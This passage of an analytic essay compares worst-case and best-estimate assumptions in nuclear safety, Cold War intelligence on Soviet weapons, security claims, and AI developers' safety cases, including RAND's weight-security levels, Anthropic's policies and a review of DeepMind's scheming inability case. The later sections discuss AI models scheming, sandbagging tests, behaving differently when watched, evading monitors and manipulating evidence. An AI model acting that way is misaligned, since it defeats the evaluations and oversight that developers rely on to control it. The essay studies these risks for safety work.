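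They relied heavily on about 400 years of historical records. If a disaster happens on average once in 1,000 years, there is a 67 per cent chance that 400 years of records won't contain one. The chance of one happening during a plant's 40-year life is still about 4 per cent, so a realistic assumption has to allow for disasters that are missing from the records.

TEPCO also had a warning. In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20 per cent chance that a great earthquake would cause a tsunami somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast within 30 years, and a chance of about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. Some experts doubted the estimate. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that such an earthquake off Fukushima could cause a tsunami that reached a height of 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study and had not built stronger defences when the tsunami struck.

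A best estimate that stated its uncertainty honestly would have given the 15.7-metre wave some weight. The Japanese government later put the cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, and 6 per cent of that is about 1.3 trillion yen, far more than a sea wall or waterproof generator rooms would have cost. Fukushima is therefore stronger evidence against dropping a disputed possibility than against realistic estimates in general.

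The height of the ground made this worse, because TEPCO had lowered a 35-metre bluff to 10 metres when it built Fukushima Daiichi. A 9-metre wave would have left the reactor buildings dry, but one a few metres higher could knock out most of the plant's electricity at once. The Safety Directors Forum calls such a sudden change a cliff edge and says conservatism matters most where one exists. At Onagawa, a plant closer to the earthquake, the builders had originally expected a wave of about 3 metres but put the reactors on ground 14.8 metres high. The wave there reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely.

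In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for a prolonged loss of their normal electricity supply. Plants can take this precaution without predicting which flood or earthquake will cause the loss.

### An adversary inside the calculation

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that AI researchers adopt several nuclear practices. They would use more than one layer of protection, keep checking the assumptions behind safety claims, and state uncertainty explicitly instead of giving a single number. They would also have outsiders try to disprove their major safety claims.

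Keivan Navaie's paper includes a pilot review of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The result still suggests a problem, because the NRC needed years of experiments and independent calculations before it could relax Appendix K with some confidence.

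Navaie doesn't propose a numerical target for AI. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but he notes that AI researchers have no comparable accident records or settled list of failures, and that the systems keep changing. He asks for stronger evidence where a failure would be worse. This is reasonable, but he also says that any chance of catastrophe above zero should count as unacceptable until researchers have analysed it exhaustively. That rule is stricter than nuclear practice, and AI developers who followed it literally could never finish the analysis, since he accepts that no set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose AI might do.

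Navaie recognises another way the comparison with nuclear power fails. An advanced AI might look for its operators' mistakes and act differently when watched, but a reactor can't. The valve failure at Three Mile Island wasn't timed to exploit a badly trained crew, and decay heat is the same whether or not an inspector is present.

Under the 59-run method, passing 59 randomly chosen tests would normally give 95 per cent confidence that an AI fails on less than 5 per cent of similar inputs. As with any random testing, that assurance is lost if the AI recognises the tests and hides unsafe behaviour, or if an attacker chooses the inputs.

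Best estimates remain useful for things that don't adapt to an AI system's defences, such as how often a computer breaks down or how quickly staff answer an alarm. AI developers who write safety cases can treat these much as nuclear engineers treat pump failures, but they need a threat model for the AI itself and for human attackers.

Nuclear regulators also treat accidents and sabotage separately. The IAEA's guide to accident analysis does not cover security. For sabotage, the NRC requires plants to defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers' skills, weapons and possible help from insiders. This description draws on intelligence about real terrorist groups, so the defences depend partly on how well intelligence analysts judge those groups.

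## When US intelligence assumed the worst about Soviet weapons

During the Cold War, US analysts had to estimate Soviet military strength even though the Soviet government hid its weapons and sometimes lied about them. Their estimates were far too high during the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, too low for most of the 1960s, and too high again on several questions after an outside review in 1976.

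### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviets launched the first two satellites that autumn. In December a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, suggested that they might be running a crash programme to build ICBMs. An August 1958 estimate said the Soviets were capable of having 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

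Those figures described what the Soviet Union could do if it tried, but analysts soon had some evidence of what it was actually doing. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that a panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met in August, there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The agencies accepted this in their next major estimate, which forecast the number of launchers because a missile without one is no immediate threat.

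| Middle of the year | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, even though they had already rejected the idea of a crash programme. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and they expected a large deployment because the Soviets kept testing the missile. The Air Force's later figures were higher still because its intelligence chief believed that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority.

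In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, explaining that the intelligence agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. The agencies had replaced a worst-case assumption with a more realistic one, though their estimates were still much too pessimistic. Senators demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. That October presidential candidate John F. Kennedy said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

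The Corona spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. The new Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy examined the photographs in January 1961. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* notes that the launchers were large enough to spot easily, but none appeared in the pictures. By September the agencies had cut their estimate to no more than 25 ICBMs. Day's *Of myths and missiles* says that another satellite mission late that year was needed to prove that there were no missiles in the unexplored parts of Siberia.

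The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact. An adversary who wants to look strong benefits when planners assume the worst, and Khrushchev was then demanding Western concessions over Berlin. A high estimate of his missiles was a cautious basis for deciding how well to protect American bombers, but it could have led the United States to make unnecessary concessions over Berlin.

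### Team B

By 1975 a board of outside advisers to the president thought the estimates had overcorrected and were understating Soviet progress. It proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The board and Bush set up three teams. Two dealt with technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its other members included two retired generals, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defense secretary.

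Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976, since declassified by the CIA), explains that its task was to find out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates indicated. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a "more somber view" of the threat. Able people can make a good case for most views in the twelve weeks the team had, so making one doesn't establish that the opposing case is worse. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), supported outside review but found that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. It thought the two technical teams had done more useful work.

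Team B mainly criticized US analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B concluded that the Soviets believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B also thought the analysts had underrated the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, and forecast that the Soviets would build perhaps 500 by early 1984. They had 235 that year, according to the journalist Fareed Zakaria. The shortfall may be partly because the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in 1979 to build no more than 30 a year. Analysts disagreed about whether the Backfire was meant to attack the United States or only targets nearer home. Team B acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft to refuel it, had practised refuelling very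 little and based it in the wrong places for an attack on America. But the team argued that the bomber could do both jobs, because every Backfire seen so far had the equipment to refuel in flight.

Historians can now compare some of the US estimates with Soviet records. Podvig (2008) did this in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, using the papers of a Soviet defence official. In the table, accuracy is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land.

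| | US estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 470 m, revised to about 400 m after Team B | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved versions of the late 1970s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Blast pressure that missile silos could withstand (pounds per square inch) | 5,000, or even 15,000–25,000 | 30–1,500 |
| ICBM warheads in the late 1980s | About 10,000, forecast in 1981–82 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

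The original estimate already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the revision overstated it further. These errors made it seem that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped justify new American missiles. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991, a decade after US intelligence judged that it had.

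He also argues that the Soviets were trying to build missiles that could survive an attack and strike back. They spent heavily on mobile missiles and electronics that could withstand radiation, and didn't deploy the guided warheads that would have made a first strike more effective. These choices are good evidence of their priorities, though they can't show what every Soviet leader hoped to do in a war.

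### When finding nothing is evidence

Team B's strangest argument concerned submarines. American missile submarines were safe because the Soviets couldn't find them in the open ocean, and the estimates predicted that this would remain true for ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as by the disturbances they leave in the water. It wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such systems unnoticed, and concluded that forecasting ten years of Soviet failure was illogical.

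A simpler explanation was that the research was going badly. If such a large effort should have produced a visible system by 1976, the lack of one was a reason to lower expectations. Some Soviet submarines did carry sensors for following another submarine's wake, but no evidence has emerged that the sensors ever endangered the American missile force.

Finding nothing is evidence against a hypothesis if that result is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose an analyst initially sees an 80 per cent chance that there is no detection system, a 10 per cent chance that there is an easily spotted one, and a 10 per cent chance that there is one hidden too well for any existing search to find. A search that would find the easily spotted system nine times out of ten then finds nothing.

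| Possibility | Chance before the search | Chance that the search finds nothing | The two multiplied | Chance after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 87.9% |
| A system that is easy to spot | 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| A well-hidden system | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 11.0% |

The products add up to 0.91, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that any system exists has fallen from 20 to about 12 per cent. The chance of a well-hidden system has risen slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent, which may be why this kind of reasoning is tempting. But an analyst who becomes more confident that a system exists after finding nothing has made a mistake, because if finding one would raise the probability, finding nothing must lower it.

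If the same search keeps finding nothing, the chance of a well-hidden system levels off at 0.10/0.90, or 11.1 per cent. To reduce that chance, the analyst needs a different kind of search that could find a well-hidden system. The same is true of safety tests on an AI model that suspects it is being tested. If the analyst responds to every new search that finds nothing by assuming the system is hidden even better, no evidence can correct that assumption.

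The Corona photographs were good evidence because large launchers are hard to hide. Suppose the early photographs covered only a fifth of the places where launchers might be. If the Soviets had 150 launchers spread over 15 sites, the chance of missing every site would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5 per cent. If they had four launchers at one site, it would be 80 per cent. Seeing no launchers was therefore about 23 times as likely with the smaller force, even with most possible locations unphotographed. The calculation assumes that the Soviets did not deliberately put their launchers where the satellites wouldn't look.

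Silence can also be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Suppose he had started by giving a secret project a 10 per cent chance, and thought there was a 90 per cent chance of such a silence if the project existed and a 5 per cent chance if it didn't. The chance of a project would then rise to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67 per cent. His inference was sound because scientists with nothing to hide would normally have kept publishing. Team B had no similar reason to expect news about a Soviet submarine-detection system if none existed.

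### Estimates that were too low

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that the US government rarely overestimated future Soviet deployments, though many critics of its defence policy had come to believe that it always exaggerated Soviet strength. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) compared 51 long-range forecasts in the Defense Secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards with what the Soviets actually deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top only nine times.

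On average, the middle forecast was 67 per cent of the actual number for ICBMs and 74 per cent for submarine-launched missiles. The forecasters were nearly right about launchers that the Soviets had already begun to build, but much worse at predicting later ones. Beyond those already begun, the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as in the middle forecast.

Wohlstetter blamed this partly on the mirror-imaging that Team B later attacked. In the mid-1960s the Soviets had roughly 200 ICBMs, which some American strategists considered enough to deter any attack. McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one. Two years later they had 570. Wohlstetter also noted that even during the missile gap, the United States had underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. By 1963 this error roughly cancelled out the overestimate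 of ICBMs.

The 51 forecasts Wohlstetter checked are not 51 independent tests, because one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made nearly all of them too low. They also begin just after the missile gap. But they do show that the government did not always overestimate. An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out worse than the official worst case, and that pessimistic officials treated the worst case as the probable one. The first claim is wrong for the weapons Wohlstetter counted, since the actual number was above the top of the range in most of his comparisons, but it fits Podvig's figures for accuracy and silo strength better. Because the errors went in both directions, a planner couldn't have corrected the estimates by always adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

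Team B's defenders pointed to the intelligence failures of the 1960s. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in separate views printed with the Senate committee's report, complained that the estimates had first said the Soviets wouldn't try to match American missile numbers, and then that they wouldn't exceed them by much. He also objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it made sense to pick people who disagreed with the official view. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and the habit of looking at each Soviet weapon in isolation.

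Moynihan's argument is a good reason to choose critics who disagree with an estimate, since they are more likely to find its weaknesses, but it doesn't show that their own estimate will be better. Wallop's test is fair, but it doesn't favour Team B now that some Soviet records are open. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. That seems too harsh on the complaint about mirror-imaging, which Wohlstetter's evidence supports for the 1960s, but Team B replaced one untested belief about Soviet thinking with another.

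Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, but he accepted that worst-case analysis has value. He wanted the director of central intelligence to give the president a list of what an adversary might do, along with a best judgement of what it was likely to do. Keeping the two separate would let a president prepare for possible actions without assuming they were likely.

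### Precautions that no evidence can remove

In a 2010 essay on worst-case thinking, Schneier makes a more general version of the complaint about Team B. He says worst-case thinking "validates ignorance" because it directs attention away from what people know and towards what they can imagine. His example is Donald Rumsfeld's remark that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Rumsfeld was defense secretary during the Team B exercise and again in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. The remark is false as a general rule, because failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there, unless the search would have been just as likely to find nothing if it were.

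Schneier also objects that worst-case thinkers expect their opponents to prove that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. He would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. This doesn't always settle who has the burden, since releasing a new AI model and imposing a new restriction on it are both changes. Ignorance can also be a good reason for caution. The forecasters of the 1960s knew a lot about the launchers they could see, but underestimated how many they couldn't see.

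Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, makes a more rigorous criticism in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come. Observation therefore can't refute the claim that a precaution is necessary for security, since a critic would have to show that some system is secure without it. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. By contrast, a single successful attack can refute the claim that a precaution is sufficient.

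New attacks therefore lead to new precautions, but no evidence leads anyone to drop old ones, and the rules can become impossible to follow. For example, experts often advise people to use a different strong password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, including which password goes with which account, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

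Comparing people who take a precaution with people who don't may not help either. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. Attackers may be ignoring one weakness because another is easier to exploit. If an attack harms one user in a million each year, researchers might have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a defence works.

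Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Evidence could refute the claim that "Lifeboats save lives when ships sink", but not the claim that "This is necessary against a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a defender can always say that no attacker so far has been motivated enough. Team B's Backfire forecast met Herley's standard because it gave a number and a date, and by 1984 anyone with a count of the bombers could see that it was wrong. Team B also suggested that a submarine-detection system might already exist, but gave no comparable way to test that suggestion.

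Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's argument "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand that airline passengers take off their shoes than to show that they needn't, but he thought people could still compare the costs and benefits of different precautions. The United States did end its shoe rule, but only in 2025, after nearly twenty years. Readers of Schneier's post added that owners can drop a precaution when a better one covers the same attacks, and that programmers can prove some software free of a whole class of flaws. Herley replied that such a proof doesn't show that the software needs to be free of those flaws. He agreed that people should discuss costs and results more, but said they would make little progress if anyone could always override evidence that a precaution did no good by appealing to a sufficiently motivated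 attacker.

The nuclear regulators who relaxed Appendix K in 1988 had an advantage over US intelligence analysts because they could heat fuel cladding in a laboratory and measure how much of the required pessimism was unnecessary. Security planners can sometimes do something similar by hiring people to attack a system with and without a precaution. If the attackers succeed equally often either way, the precaution has failed a fair test against attackers of that skill, though its defenders can still argue that it would have stopped a better attacker.

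## What AI developers assume about thieves and about their own models

AI developers also have to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, whether that attacker is someone trying to steal a model or the model itself, which may have goals its developers didn't intend. Developers mostly make realistic assumptions about thieves, naming the attackers they expect to stop and leaving out some of the strongest. When they assess the model itself, they often assume the worst about its intentions and then try to show that it lacks the ability to act on them.

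### RAND's five classes of thief

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

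RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. It then defined a security level for each class.

| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and the company's own employees |
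| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

By definition, each class can do whatever the weaker ones can, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. For example, RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

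The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary. Most general security standards let each organisation define its own needs, so organisations differ widely on what counts as good security. RAND thought this reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but not when a theft could harm everyone else. It also noted that AI companies often specified in their safety policies which attackers a model should be safe from, but didn't yet include concrete plans for stopping them.

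To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and had experts score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Most were included because someone had used them against a real system. RAND also included a few that several experts said they knew from unpublished cases, or that most of the experts who commented thought likely to appear soon. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but much less about states, the most dangerous class, so the scores for states are the least reliable.

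RAND warned that its assessments might be too low. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the strongest states' attacks they knew of had never become public. Anyone who counts only known attacks will therefore underestimate these states, much as US forecasters in the 1960s underestimated the Soviet missiles they couldn't yet see. Team B also argued from hidden capabilities, but it had no witnesses to the submarine-detection system it imagined, whereas RAND's experts were reporting attacks they said they knew about. Outsiders can't check this testimony, but it is better evidence of a hidden capability than the fact that no one has seen it.

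The scheme doesn't tell a company which attackers to expect. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to the ideas behind a model, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation. That report calls its framework conditional, meaning that it describes the security a company would probably need against whichever class of attacker the company chooses to plan for.

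### Whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures under which the company released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. Anthropic applied this standard, known as ASL-3, based on a conservative assumption about the model's abilities. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it couldn't rule that out.

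Anthropic's assumptions about thieves were closer to a best estimate. The standard covered political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It also covered broad, untargeted attacks by states, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, nor about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. In a summary from the same month, Anthropic described the aim as strong protection against non-state attackers.

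Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because it thought they were unlikely to try. It was mainly worried that someone with a basic scientific education might use the model to make a biological or chemical weapon, and a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from that sort of help. This is a good argument about expected loss as long as the state keeps the model to itself.

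Anthropic's standard covered theft by "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. These names are misleading because they refer to access rather than hacking skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore did not cover theft by the employees in the best position to steal the model. RAND's similarly named SL3 does include insiders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

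Anthropic records that, until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for widening the exclusion. The weapons danger involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of writing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. The other danger it considered, an AI sabotaging the company's own work, generally doesn't depend on theft.

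A small number of employees can still be a serious risk, even though it makes sense to concentrate on the likelier route. If 200 people could reach the weights and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent. A single thief who published the weights would also give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic expected that it could strengthen its safeguards against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but nobody can recall published weights. By 2024 RAND knew of one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was then among the best in the world.

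Anthropic still supervised these employees despite the exclusion. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure computers. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would give the company time to notice a theft even if the thief controlled much of the system. Such a limit doesn't depend on guessing who the thief is, so it can work even against attackers whom the company never promised to stop.

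### The policy in force in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy now recommends what developers should be able to argue, and about which attackers, as models become more capable. It previously listed fixed controls for future models, which Anthropic found too rigid.

| What the AI can do | Whom the developer should be able to stop | Security against theft |
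|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Well-resourced teams | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Anyone, including teams backed by leading states and malicious employees | Roughly SL4, with controls on staff up to the chief executive |

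The last row therefore includes the employees whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. However, SL4 looks too low for that row. RAND designed that level to defend against the standard operations of leading agencies, and an AI that could do the work of a whole research laboratory might attract a top-priority operation. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attacker. It also says that developers needn't treat one another as thieves if they all belong to a credible safety regime, which would make an agreement between rivals a partial substitute for security.

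These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 1998 about careful and careless builders. But every developer can use this argument, and if all of them do, none will meet the standard. Anthropic does promise to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Its own plan for the last row includes central logs of all critical AI development work and research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

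Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the industry should protect models at each threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capabilities.

### Assuming bad intentions and measuring abilities

A model with bad intentions may behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching, so good behaviour doesn't prove good intentions. An inability argument doesn't depend on the model's intentions being good. The developer assumes they are bad and tries to show by measurement that the model couldn't do severe harm anyway.

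Google DeepMind published such an argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, by a model that the company uses internally. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the model is misaligned.
2. To cause severe harm, it would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and where it is running and can use this knowledge.
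3. Tests show that it lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. It therefore can't cause severe harm, whatever it wants.

Step 2 relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

Testing for two abilities means the argument can still hold if one set of tests is wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the stealth tests missed an ability, and the same chance for the tests of situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is only 1 per cent. But the extra tests don't make step 2 more reliable. If that step also has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the argument as a whole has about an 11 per cent chance of failing.

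*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of the argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly and for releasing the tests.

Five tests of stealth covered hiding the traces of a forbidden action, getting prohibited content past a monitor, breaking rules during a long strategic task, working out a pattern in the oversight, and influencing a person's decision unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two, which the reviewers considered the most informative. The test of influence was less reassuring, because current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also generally failed the 11 tests of situational awareness. DeepMind concluded that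 the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

### Severe harm without great stealth

The reviewers challenged step 2 by looking for cases of severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

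At both companies, a single change to an important system got past the usual checks, though nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers argued that if an honest mistake can do this, a misaligned AI with the same access wouldn't need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind had itself listed reasons why an AI might need less stealth than a person: it may work faster, have more opportunities to do harm, write code that the people checking it can't follow, or have weaker supervision because close supervision is expensive. The reviewers added that DeepMind had promised threat modelling and examples to support the comparison with employees but had provided little more than a short paragraph.

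How much this objection damages the argument depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind didn't define the term in its case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The Knight Capital loss falls below it. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and CrowdStrike's update probably falls short of that. The examples therefore refute step 2 for a billion-dollar accident but not for an AI takeover. A takeover would more plausibly require great stealth, because it would probably take many successful actions, any of which might alert someone. DeepMind didn't make this distinction or mention scheming in its headline claim, which was that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if misaligned.

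### What a failed test proves

The reviewers object to step 3 because a model may fail a test for reasons other than inability. It may be sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. An inability argument starts from the assumption that the model has bad intentions, which would give it a motive to hide its abilities from the people measuring them. A model with even modest awareness of its situation might also be able to hide them. Relying on the test results therefore means assuming that the model lacks some of the awareness the tests are meant to detect. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out and no measures to prevent it.

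The eleven tests of situational awareness also overlapped. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in a log, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model with the ability would still fail any one test half the time, perhaps because it gave up too soon. It would fail all eleven tests only 0.05 per cent of the time if they were independent, so eleven failures would be strong evidence that it lacked the ability. It would fail all three distinct tests 12.5 per cent of the time, so those failures would be much weaker evidence.

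The tests also mainly examined the model on its own. The reviewers diagrammed the system that a company would use, with memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and the model was one of eleven components. A deployed model might be given facts about its situation in its instructions, or accumulate them in memory over many sessions, while a model in a test must discover them.

They concluded that the results were moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the things DeepMind had tested, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. This seems fair, though they held the case to a demanding standard by treating it as support for a decision to deploy the model, and they admitted that they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. DeepMind's framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

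The circularity is also less serious for a weak model, so the inability argument is most convincing for models that few people would worry about anyway. To fail on purpose, a model has to recognise the test and then fail convincingly. If it plans badly even on tasks where it has every reason to do well, its failures on the stealth tests probably reflect real inability.

### Why the argument expires

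DeepMind applied its case only to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over the next four months. The reviewers thought this limit was too informal, because developers are working hard to give models the abilities that would make the argument false. An assistant can do more for its users if it understands where it is running or plans well, and an honest tutor needs the same sense of what other people believe that deception requires.

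It may be hard to tell when the argument no longer holds. A sufficiently stealthy model would defeat the tests for stealth and could get much the same results as a model without the ability, so a developer who relies on those tests for a warning may never get one. The reviewers therefore wanted the developer to state in advance what would invalidate the argument, such as a new version of the model, wider use or a jump in ability on other tests.

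Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had done so was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. It had already promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

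Anthropic's policy now expects this change. A developer's case that its AI won't commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to combine several kinds of evidence:

- Restrictions and code review leave the AI few opportunities for sabotage.
- Tests show that it can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody notices.
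- The company monitors what the AI does.
- The AI isn't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

The first three are compatible with assuming that the AI's intentions are bad, while the last replaces that assumption with a judgement about what its intentions are. While a model is weak, a developer can assume bad intentions without restricting it much, because it couldn't do much harm. Once it is capable, the same assumption may require restrictions that remove much of its usefulness, so developers have a strong incentive to show that its intentions are good. A capable model can also fake the evidence more easily. Anthropic warns that very capable AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that the assessment must then consider whether they have manipulated key evidence.

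No case of this kind will stay valid for long. Anthropic plans to publish a general risk report every three to six months and to analyse an individual model sooner if it is significantly more capable than the models already covered.

### What other industries expect of a safety case

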